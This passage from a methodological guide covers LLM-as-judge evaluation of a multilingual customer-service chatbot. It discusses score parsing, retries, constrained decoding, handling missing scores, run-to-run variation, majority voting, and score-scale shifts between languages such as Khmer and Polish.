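The cheapest remedy for messy output is a better parser, the part of the program that finds the score. Laddha and colleagues describe one for scores from 1 to 5. It looks for these patterns in order and stops at the first match:

1. The last number inside a "boxed" command, which mathematicians use to frame a final answer.
2. The last number in bold.
3. The last number in double square brackets.
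4. A labelled score, such as "Score: 4" or "4 out of 5".
5. The last whole number from 1 to 5 anywhere in the output.

If nothing matches, the parser records no score. Taking the last match makes sense because a judge may mention several scores before settling on one. The fifth step is risky. It reads "I'd give this a 4. Only sentence 2 sounds odd" as a 2. It also turns every "3–4" into a 4, so a judge that often gives ranges will look more generous than it is. Depending on how the programmer defines a whole number, "3.5" could become a 5.

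The order of the parser's steps can also cause mistakes. Because it looks for a bold number before a labelled one, it would extract 2 instead of 4 from "The reply has **2** awkward phrases. Score: 4". A similar parser for one-word verdicts would read "I can't say that this is correct" as "correct".

Small choices like these can change a study's results. Temkit's first parser checked for "no" before it checked for "yes", so it counted many hedged answers as "no". A more balanced parser changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes", about 2% of the data at that point. The estimated effect of earlier answers grew from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations. The error had made the effect look smaller, but a similar error could just as easily create a false effect in another study.

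For scores it plans to publish, the team should accept only answers in the requested format and count everything else as a failure. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this and never rounded a malformed answer to the nearest valid one. A more lenient parser is still useful for finding out what went wrong.

A judge that answers in Khmer may write the score as ៤, which a parser that looks only for the characters 1 to 5 will miss. Translated field names can also cause errors, so it is safer to keep them in English even if the rest of the prompt is in another language. If the judge writes its explanations in English, the team can check the parser without a Khmer reader by comparing 100 raw outputs with the scores in its database.

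### Retries and a second model

The program can also retry a failed call. At temperature 0, an identical call will usually fail in the same way, so the program needs to change something before retrying, such as raising the temperature, increasing the output limit or adding a reminder about the format.

Changing the prompt can also change the score. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked judges to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, using two wordings of the same instruction. On average across 19 judges, scores matched 18 percentage points less often between the two wordings than between two identical calls. Most changes were only one point, but that is enough to matter when two chatbot versions are close. If only a few calls fail, the team can retry them and mark the new scores. If a tenth of the Amharic calls fail, it would do better to fix the prompt and rerun all the Amharic texts.

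A high limit on output length wastes tokens when a judge repeats itself until it reaches the limit. Under the 10,000-token limit that Katzy and colleagues used, one such output uses as many tokens as 200 outputs of 50 tokens. But a limit that is too low cuts off judges that reason before they answer. Laddha and colleagues couldn't test three such models with a limit of ten tokens, because the models would have used all ten before reaching a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens, so that differences between judges wouldn't come from different limits.

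When the judge hedges instead of giving a score, retrying until it gives one is a bad idea. There may be a good reason for the missing score, such as a language switch halfway through the reply being rated, and the eventual score will look as trustworthy as any other.

Another option is to have a second model extract the score from the judge's answer. It can handle unusual phrasing that a parser would miss, but it requires an extra call. It can also make up a score where there isn't one, so its instructions should allow it to return "none". The second model should be given only the judge's answer, not the chatbot's reply. Otherwise it may rate the reply itself, and the final scores would mix two judges' ratings.

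### Forcing a valid format

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output while the judge is writing. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the required format, rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and picks the next token as usual. If the format allows only a whole number from 1 to 5 in the fluency field, the judge can't write "good", "3–4" or 8.

Allowing only numbers may force the judge to give a score when it would otherwise have given none. Suppose that, just before the score, a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to "unable to rate", 0.2 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 2. If the format allows only numbers, the probability of a 4 rises to 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 and that of a 2 to 0.33. The program will probably receive a 4, with no sign that the judge's most likely answer was "unable to rate". The team's failure rate would fall to zero, but some of its scores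 would be little better than guesses.

In the coherence task, five of the 25 judges sometimes answered "UNCLEAR", even though the instructions offered only the numbers 1 to 5. A team that uses constrained decoding should therefore include "cannot rate" among the permitted answers. This option may make judges abstain more often, so the trial calls should use the same options as the full run.

Even with constrained decoding, the output can reach its length limit or the provider can block the call. The format also has to require a number in each field, since the empty answers from Qwen3 VL 235B were valid JSON.

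### Reasoning first, formatting second

The explanation can influence the score only if the judge writes it first; otherwise it becomes a justification of a score the judge has already given.

The reasoning can go inside the JSON or in ordinary prose before it. Katzy and colleagues' step-by-step prompt put the reasoning in a JSON field before the list of errors. This prompt gave the highest agreement with the experts, although the differences between prompts were mostly smaller than the variation within each one. It also produced some of the worst failures, including the empty Polish and Dutch answers.

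Laddha and colleagues instead let their judges reason in prose and then write the verdict inside a "boxed" command. Thirteen of the 16 judges returned a readable verdict more than 99% of the time. This suggests that prose followed by a short, fixed ending is more reliable than reasoning inside JSON, but the evidence is indirect because the two studies used different models, tasks and languages.

Reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't always make a judge more accurate. It raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about who or what a pronoun refers to. But on maths problems, eight of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested both ways did better with a one-word verdict. We can't infer much about fluency from either result, and explanations had mixed effects in the multilingual PRIMEAPE tests.

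For the chatbot team, a final line such as "First reply: 4, 5. Second reply: 3, 5" after the explanation is probably enough. If the team needs JSON, a second call can convert that line, so a formatting failure doesn't require a new judgment. With only four numbers, an ordinary parser can do the conversion without a second call.

### How much the missing scores could matter

Some scores will still be missing after all these remedies. Most programs then report a complete-case score, the average over texts with a valid verdict. This can make the system with more missing scores look better.

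Suppose a judge rates 1,000 texts from each of two systems on a scale of 1 to 5. System A gets 980 valid scores with an average of 3.7, and System B gets 800 with an average of 3.9. B appears to lead by 0.2. We don't know what the missing scores would have been, but they can't be lower than 1 or higher than 5, so we can work out the lowest and highest possible averages:

| | System A | System B |
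|---|---|---|
| Valid scores | 980 | 800 |
| Complete-case score | 3.70 | 3.90 |
| Average if every missing score is 1 | (980 × 3.7 + 20 × 1) / 1,000 = 3.65 | (800 × 3.9 + 200 × 1) / 1,000 = 3.32 |
| Average if every missing score is 5 | (980 × 3.7 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 = 3.73 | (800 × 3.9 + 200 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.12 |

A's average must be between 3.65 and 3.73, and B's between 3.32 and 4.12. The ranges overlap, so B's lead is uncertain. On this scale, the width of each range is four times the share of missing scores, so A's range is 0.08 wide and B's is 0.8 wide.

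The extremes are unlikely, since they require every missing text to be terrible or perfect. A more realistic check is to calculate how low B's missing texts would have to score to erase its lead. If A's average is 3.7, they would have to average (3,700 − 3,120) / 200 = 2.9, one point below B's valid scores. An average that low is quite possible if the judge failed mainly on garbled replies, but much less likely if the failures came from a missing comma. The team can read 30 or 40 of the failed texts, or have a native reader do so, to see which explanation fits.

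Evaluators can also compare the systems on only the questions where both have valid scores. This removes the advantage a system gains when the judge skips its hardest questions, but the result then applies only to the remaining questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the three Claude judges this way and had to drop 63 of 250 questions.

Even a modest failure rate can leave a small effect in doubt. Temkit calculated that the main result of −0.17 standard deviations could lie anywhere from −0.32 to −0.03, which is close to no effect, depending on what the 7.1% of unreadable answers would have been. Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish only that Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict stayed the same under both wordings for between 49% and 75% of the prompts.

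These ranges account only for the missing scores, not for the uncertainty from using a sample of texts or for any errors in the scores the judge did give.

### What to log and report

For every call, the team should save:

- The exact judge version, date, language, prompt, temperature and length limit.
- The complete raw output and the provider's reason for stopping.
- The score and the parsing rule that found it.
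- The number of attempts, and what changed between them.
- The type of failure, if there was one.

If the team keeps the raw outputs, it can correct a parsing mistake later without paying for the calls again. Before the full run, it should also decide how many missing scores it will tolerate. A limit of 2% would keep the range no wider than 0.08.

When the judge scores each pair of replies in both orders, it may produce a valid score in only one order. That score may be too high or too low because of the reply's position, so the program should retry the failed order and, if that fails again, treat the reply's average as missing.

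The published results should then show the failures separately for each judge and language. For one judge's 600 Khmer calls, the fluency results might look like this:

| Outcome | Calls |
|---|---|
| Valid on the first attempt | 546 |
| Valid after a retry | 24 |
| Hedge or "cannot rate" | 12 |
| Refusal | 6 |
| Malformed, empty or truncated | 12 |
| **Total** | **600** |

If the 570 valid scores for the new chatbot average 3.8, the team should report that average, that 5% of scores are missing, and that the average could be anywhere from 3.66 to 3.86 if the missing scores were included.

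## Repeating the evaluation and reading the variation

The team's 570 valid Khmer scores come from a single run, and some would change if the team made the same calls again. In 2026 tests at temperature 0, between 0.1% and 21% of verdicts differed between two identical runs, depending on the judge and the texts, while total scores changed far less. Repeating the run can therefore be essential if the team will use individual verdicts, but nearly worthless if it will use only the average.

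### Why identical calls give different verdicts

Setting the temperature to 0 stops the random sampling of tokens but doesn't remove all the variation between runs. The remaining variation comes mostly from rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

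A language model makes an enormous number of such additions for every token, and their order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies changes in this batch size as the main cause of variation at temperature 0, rather than the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed. The post shows that a typical calculation gives exactly the same result each time if the batch stays the same. But the batch size changes with traffic, which users can't see or control.

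The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines sent Qwen3 235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different versions. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A team that runs an open model on its own hardware can accept that delay, but with a commercial service, the provider decides whether to use such software.

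A judge that explains its reasoning before scoring has many more chances to diverge between runs than one that returns only a number. Fixing the random seed doesn't eliminate this variation, because the seed controls only the random draw. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark for public administration, reported that GPT-4o mini's scores still varied at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

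The provider may also switch a general model name to a new version without any change in the team's program. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared the scores that two successive versions of Claude Sonnet gave the same answers to Zheng and colleagues' questions. Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 8.33 out of 10, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. A team that tracked its chatbot through such an update might think the chatbot had got worse.

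Calling a dated version of the model prevents this, but only until the provider retires it. Ayyagari planned a similar comparison of two Gemini Pro versions but had to drop it because the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study.

### Rerunning and replicating

A rerun uses the same judge, prompt, settings and texts, so it measures only run-to-run reliability. A replication changes one of these to test whether the conclusion depends on it.

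A result can hold across many reruns with one judge and still fail with another. Ayyagari tested 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model scoring above an older one from the same company. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge used to test them.

A change in a judge's results is hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary when the same evaluation is rerun. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding and maths questions. Yorke presented each pair in both orders, at temperature 0 and with a dated model version. Changing the judge's prompt to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes between a win, a tie and a loss. But rerunning the original prompt changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning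 the new one changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves only about 6.7 percentage points attributable to the new prompt.

In an earlier test from May 2026, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes but moved the total score by only 0.18 points out of 100. Repeating the original GPT-4.1 test in August, without specifying a dated version of the model, changed about 19% of outcomes. Yorke later found at least as much variation between runs on the same day, so there was no sign that an update had altered the judge over the summer.

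### How often verdicts change

Researchers use "flip rate" for two different quantities. Suppose a judge prefers the first reply in 80% of runs and the second in 20%. The flip rate as defined here is 20%, the share of runs that depart from the usual verdict. The second quantity is the chance that two runs disagree, which is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Ayyagari and Yorke report this second quantity, so their figures aren't directly comparable with flip rates in the first sense.

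*Rating Roulette* measured agreement with alpha instead. Three open models each judged 761 comparisons of chatbot conversations three times, with random sampling. Alpha across the three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. When the models scored news summaries, DeepSeek and Qwen were much less consistent on fluency than on coherence. That is a warning for the chatbot team. However, alpha also falls when most texts deserve the same score, and most of the summaries may have been fluent.

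In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each comparison far more often. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across all tasks, with an average of 2.9% on 14 of them and 23.6% on the other 15. If the disputed tasks mostly split between two verdicts, two runs would disagree on between 14% and 21% of tasks.

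Part of that variation may come from the order of the answers, because Yagubyan randomized it for every call. If a judge always picked the first answer shown, each answer would win about half of the 50 comparisons, and the flip rate would be close to 50% even though the judge was consistent. Yagubyan's test for position bias can't show how much of the variation comes from order, because the paper uses "A" both for the first answer shown and for the answer that GPT-4o mini wrote.

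At temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but one task still had a flip rate of 50%, which is what a fixed preference for one position would produce. The 13.6% probably reflects both noise and order effects. To separate them, the team would have to run each order several times and compare only runs with the same order.

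Ayyagari avoided this problem by keeping the order fixed. Four judges evaluated answers from ten models, ten times each, at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, they compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. On Zheng and colleagues' questions, they scored each answer separately, and Ayyagari checked how often the higher-scoring model in a pair changed. The table shows how often two runs disagreed.

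| Judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Zheng and colleagues' questions, first turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 | 12.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | – | 14.71 |

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. With Gemini on Arena-Hard, only 12.5% got more than one verdict in ten runs, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates could be somewhat higher than those in the table, because the platform may have returned stored answers to some of the repeated calls.

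Yorke's 21.2% is far above anything in the table, probably in part because Yorke deliberately chose two evenly matched models, which made many of the comparisons close. Each outcome also combined two calls, and a slight preference in one of them was enough to turn a tie into a win. Yorke suggests that the output format may matter most, since GPT-4.1's verdicts were inconsistent on only 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts when it gave them without reasoning. But output format explains little of the gap between the two studies, because Ayyagari's judges also wrote explanations before their verdicts.

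More repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a judge that calls more ties has fewer chances to pick different winners across runs. GPT-4.1 called 43.5% of the pairs ties when it returned only a verdict, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned first.

### Clear winners from nearly equal scores

A judge can consistently prefer one answer and still give both almost the same score. Yagubyan's two judges also scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10, 50 times. The average gap between the two answers to a task was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. When the judges compared the answers directly, they gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three tasks in ten.

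The evidence doesn't fully support Yagubyan's conclusion that pairwise judging turns weak or nonexistent differences into apparent winners. The judges could have declared a tie. The statistical test also pooled all 29 tasks, so it could miss real differences if each model wrote the better answer to some of them. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to show a difference.

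A more likely explanation is that judges notice small differences more easily when they see two texts side by side, which fits the MENLO results. A 90% win rate would then mean that the judge nearly always prefers the new chatbot, but not that the new chatbot is much better, so the team should report the average score gap along with the win rate.

Single pointwise scores are also noisy. In Yagubyan's data, one answer's score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 between runs. The difference between two single scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √2 = 0.85, so if one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9 in one run each, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

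### Why totals stay stable

Random changes to verdicts mostly cancel out in a total. Yorke's three runs of the original prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, but 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards its rival, a net change of seven. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the rest, about 2% of all prompts, reversed the winner.

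The changes were concentrated among close comparisons. If the judge had scored a pair as an exact tie in a separate run, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for the pairs with the strongest preferences.

If errors are independent, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. Dalerci and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 German items per task. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to its source, an item's score had a standard deviation of 0.043 between runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of 200 items should then have a standard deviation of 0.043 / √200 ≈ 0.003, which gives a 95% interval about 0.012 wide. The actual interval was 0.014 wide. Across all four measures, interval widths ranged from 0.009 to 0.021.

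Even these small movements can change a ranking if the systems are close. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs of Yorke's original prompt. In Ayyagari's tests, the top five were the same in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. A stable total is therefore good evidence that the average is repeatable, but it gives little support to the verdict on a particular reply or to a one-place lead in the ranking.

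### Majority votes and averages

If the team needs a reliable verdict on each reply, it can run the judge several times and take the majority. Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict with probability p, there are only two possible verdicts, and the runs are independent. A majority of three runs matches the usual verdict if at least two of them do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The table also shows the result for five runs and for a value of p much closer to 0.5.

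| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Voting helps a good deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second. At 0.55, the team would need about 270 runs for a majority vote to match the judge's more frequent verdict 95% of the time, so it would do better to call the two replies equal.

The same pattern explains why Yagubyan needed so many runs. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Three runs raised that to 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. Three would have been enough for 95% if every task had been equally stable, but most of the flips came from a minority of difficult tasks. The stable tasks did reach 95% with three runs, while the unstable ones reached only 90% with 15 and were still below 95% with 50. Eleven runs is therefore a poor general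 rule, since most replies need fewer and the rest need more.

Voting can also make a judge agree slightly more with human raters. In *Rating Roulette*, the three open models classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original articles. The accuracy figures below weight the two classes equally.

| Judge | One run, with sampling (%) | Majority of three (%) | Sampling turned off (%) |
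|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The paper also concludes that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The gains from voting are more convincing, though a better model helped far more than two extra runs did.

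For numerical scores, the team can average the runs instead. The formula for the reliability of several human raters' average score, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, also works for repeated runs of one judge. Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check AI-written plans for an asteroid-mining competition against 26 true-or-false criteria, with one point for each. If one run of such a judge has a reliability of 0.748, the average of five runs has a reliability of:

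(5 × 0.748) / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.74 / 3.992 = 0.937

That is a large improvement for a team that wants to rank individual plans, but reliability also depends on how much the plans differ. Zhu's critique of classical test theory demonstrated this problem for a related coefficient. If the judge's random errors stayed the same but the plans' scores had only a quarter of the variance, the reliability of one run would be 0.43, and that of five runs 0.79. A team therefore can't apply a reliability figure from a varied benchmark to its own customer-service replies, which are fairly similar to one another.

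### More runs or more texts

For an average score, new texts are usually worth more than new runs. Suppose the variance of the scores is 1 between texts and 0.25 between runs on the same text. With n texts and k runs of each, the standard error of the average, which is its typical random error, is:

√(1/n + 0.25/(nk))

The table compares three ways to spend up to 1,000 judge calls.

| Texts | Runs per text | Calls | Standard error |
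|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.079 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 |

Running each of the 200 texts five times barely improves the estimate of the average score, because the main uncertainty is whether those 200 texts are typical. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay above 0.070. The same five runs would raise the reliability of each text's score from 0.80 to 0.95, so they are more useful if the team cares about individual texts than if it cares about the average.

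Ayyagari's results fit this calculation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. The number was still six after Ayyagari removed the judge's random variation, because 500 prompts were too few to separate such similar models.

Reruns make more sense when new texts are expensive. With the variances above, judging every text a second time is a better use of money than adding texts only if obtaining each new text costs more than eight judge calls. Chatbot replies are cheap to generate, but realistic customer questions in Khmer may not be. Reruns also matter more if the team has already judged every text it cares about, such as a fixed list of 50 standard replies. Those texts don't have to represent any others, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's random variation.

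When the team compares two chatbots on the same questions, the calculation should instead use the difference between the chatbots' scores on each question. Hard questions may lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. The variance between texts may therefore shrink more than the variance between runs, which would make reruns relatively more useful.

### Errors that every run shares

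Averaging reduces only the error that changes from run to run. If a judge always wrongly takes a point off for a Khmer regional expression, the average of 100 runs will also be a point too low. This mistake doesn't count as error in classical test theory, which defines the "true" score as the judge's average over infinitely many runs.

The beta-binomial model shows how shared errors limit voting. Instead of giving the judge the same 80% chance of being right on every text, the model gives each text its own chance and draws it from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. On an easy text the judge might be right 99% of the time, and on a misleading one only 10%. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, the average accuracy is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two runs' errors is:

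ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

When ρ is 0, every text is equally difficult and errors are independent. As ρ rises, the judge's errors fall increasingly on the same texts. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote when a single run is right 80% of the time.

| Runs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.17 (a = 4, b = 1) | ρ = 0.5 (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
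| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

With unlimited runs, the vote is right on every text where the judge is right more than half the time, and wrong on all the others. So at a correlation of 0.5, repetition can't raise the accuracy above 83%. The team can't estimate the correlation from reruns alone, because that requires knowing which verdicts are right. But a judge that almost never changes its verdict probably has a high correlation, since it repeats its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

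Using a different judge may expose errors that rerunning the same one can't. When Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 on the same German items, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, but only 0.043 to 0.054 between runs of GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score of the three on 90% of the items, often because it required explicit support in the source where Llama accepted a reasonable inference. Ten runs of GPT-4o mini would estimate its score precisely, but they wouldn't show that other judges are more lenient or which standard is right.

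Different judges can also overlook the same thing. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive law, and the official rules don't cover how to mark that omission. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

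The models mostly agreed with the two lenient examiners. 22 of the 26 gave those three answers an average score of at least 5, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 5.5. A panel of these models would have made the lenient reading look almost unanimous. The result shows that 26 judges from several companies can miss a reading that a qualified person finds reasonable, although three answers to one question are a small sample and the strict examiner wasn't necessarily right.

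Akarajaradwong and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, for all 15 answers. A judge that uses so little of the scale may look stable in reruns because small changes in its reasoning seldom move it from one score to the other. The team should check how many different scores a judge uses before treating a low flip rate as a strength.

### Planning the repeats

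A small pilot is enough to measure the variation. The team could run each judge five times on 50 replies in a language, which takes 250 calls per judge for each order of the replies. The variance of each reply's five scores, averaged over the 50 replies, estimates the variance between runs. The variance of the 50 replies' average scores, minus a fifth of the variance between runs, estimates the variance between texts. The team can then put both estimates into the standard-error formula to plan its budget.

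The team can then decide what to add:

- Add texts if the aim is an average score or a comparison of two chatbots, and more texts are available at a reasonable price.
- Rerun the judge if someone will act on individual verdicts, for example to block a reply or choose training examples. Three runs are a sensible start, with more only for replies on which they disagree. If five runs still split three to two, the team should report a tie or ask a reader.
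- Rerun a sample whenever the prompt or model changes, so that normal variation doesn't look like an effect of the change.
- Add a different judge if the conclusion could depend on one model's standards. If the two disagree consistently, more runs of either won't settle the matter, and the team needs human ratings.

A fixed set of control texts can reveal updates to the judge model. The team could choose 100 replies and have the model judge them again before each new evaluation. If two runs normally disagree on 5% of verdicts, about five verdicts should change. If twelve or more change, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 checks, the team should investigate before comparing new scores with old ones.

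Other researchers can repeat the study only if the team keeps more than the final averages. Along with the call logs, it should archive:

- Every text the judge saw, including the comparison replies, and the order in which it saw them.
- The code that extracted and averaged the scores.
- The scores from each run separately, with the number of runs planned in advance and the rule for combining them.
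- The service that hosted the judge, and the model version it reported if that differs from the name in the request.
- The control texts and their scores on each date.

A commercial judge may no longer be available when someone tries to replicate the result. If the team also runs one open model and saves its weights and software, others can at least repeat that part of the evaluation exactly.

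## Testing the judge in each language

The team has to test the judge separately in each language, because a judge that returns the same Khmer scores on every run may still be much worse at rating Khmer than English. If the team has a few native readers, it can measure how often the judge agrees with them, but otherwise it can only look for signs that the judge rates poorly.

### Why English results may not carry over

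The judge model may have a weak command of the language. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, published in November 2026, tested three judges on whether they could check proposed answers to the same multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen3.8 27B scored 89.9% in English but only 66.4% in Burmese. GPT-6.1 dropped much less, from 97.3% to 94.9%.

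Fluency is harder to judge than facts because a text can be understandable and still sound wrong. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) asked three Estonian speakers to read AI-written customer-support dialogues. The readers found them logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English. An LLM judge that relies mainly on English patterns to process Estonian might not penalize such phrases. Almaghout and colleagues found that LLM judges also miss dialect errors in Egyptian Arabic.

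A judge can also misread the culture. In the study of Indic languages by Watts and colleagues (2024), which Doğruöz and colleagues describe, GPT-4 agreed less with people on answers that involved cultural nuance. A judge might miss, for example, that a grammatical Khmer reply addresses an older customer like a friend.

A judge may also use the rating scale differently from one language to the next. The first signs of this came from *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4 with more than 20,000 human judgments in English and eight other languages. Three people rated each text. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict almost perfectly in English (a weighted F1 of 0.97, against 0.98 between people), but less well in Czech (0.82 against 0.89) and Japanese (0.78 against 0.91). It gave most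 texts the top score, even when the raters disagreed. The raters liked most of the texts too, so the paper acknowledges that it's unclear how much of the agreement came from good judgment and how much from GPT-4's tendency to give high scores.

### When the scale shifts between languages

Suppose Polish and Khmer readers use the scale in the same way, and a judge rates Polish texts exactly as readers do but rates every Khmer text half a point higher than readers do.

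| Chatbot version | Readers' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Polish, old | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Polish, new | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Khmer, old | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Khmer, new | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The judge correctly rates the new version higher in both languages. But it rates the chatbot higher in Khmer than in Polish, while readers do the opposite. If the team requires an average rating of 4 before launch, the Khmer version will pass when it should fail.

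Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found shifts of about this size in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They gave the same questions and responses in 23 languages to four LLM judges, including Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, and four reward models, which output a number directly and are mostly used to train chatbots. The LLM judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores for Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, and those for French, Italian and Spanish among the lowest. Two further judges showed the same pattern, with gaps of up to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.28 for Qwen3 32B. The paper compares these shifts to restaurant ratings, since 3.5 stars is excellent on the Japanese site Tabelog while 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States.

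Translated instructions may explain part of the LLM judges' shift, because each judge received its rubric in the language of the text. They can't explain all of it, because the reward models had no rubric and also favoured lower-resource languages. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, since it should lower the scores of translated responses, but English responses scored among the lowest.

The usual test for these evaluators, whether they pick the better of two responses, does not show whether they score every language by the same standard. Zhou and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages. The share of responses above it differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, although the reward models often picked the better response more than 90% of the time. In the safety tests, one reward model passed 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

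Models may give higher scores when their uncertainty is higher. The reward models gave higher scores to languages whose text was harder for them to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But within a single language, chat responses that were harder to predict mostly scored lower, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

The direction of the shift also depends on the judge and the prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues tested four open judges on human-written answers to questions. English answers scored 0.25 points higher than answers in low-resource languages with one English prompt and 0.20 points lower with another. Katzy and colleagues' judges rated code comments too harshly in English and mostly too leniently in other languages. The team can't rely on a correction from another study, so it has to measure the shift for its own judge and prompt.

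In the study by Zhou and colleagues, adjusting for each language's average shift reduced the gap in pass rates by 60.9%. Some of the gap remained because the spread of scores also differed between languages. The adjustment depends on knowing which language a text is in, which is difficult if customers mix languages. In one set of prompts that mixed English and Hindi, a standard language detector labelled 44% as English.

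### The same content in different languages

Researchers can test a judge without readers by using parallel texts, which have the same content in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025) used them to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B in 25 languages. The judges marked reference answers as correct or incorrect, or rated them on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers came from five tasks, including question answering, summarization and translation. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

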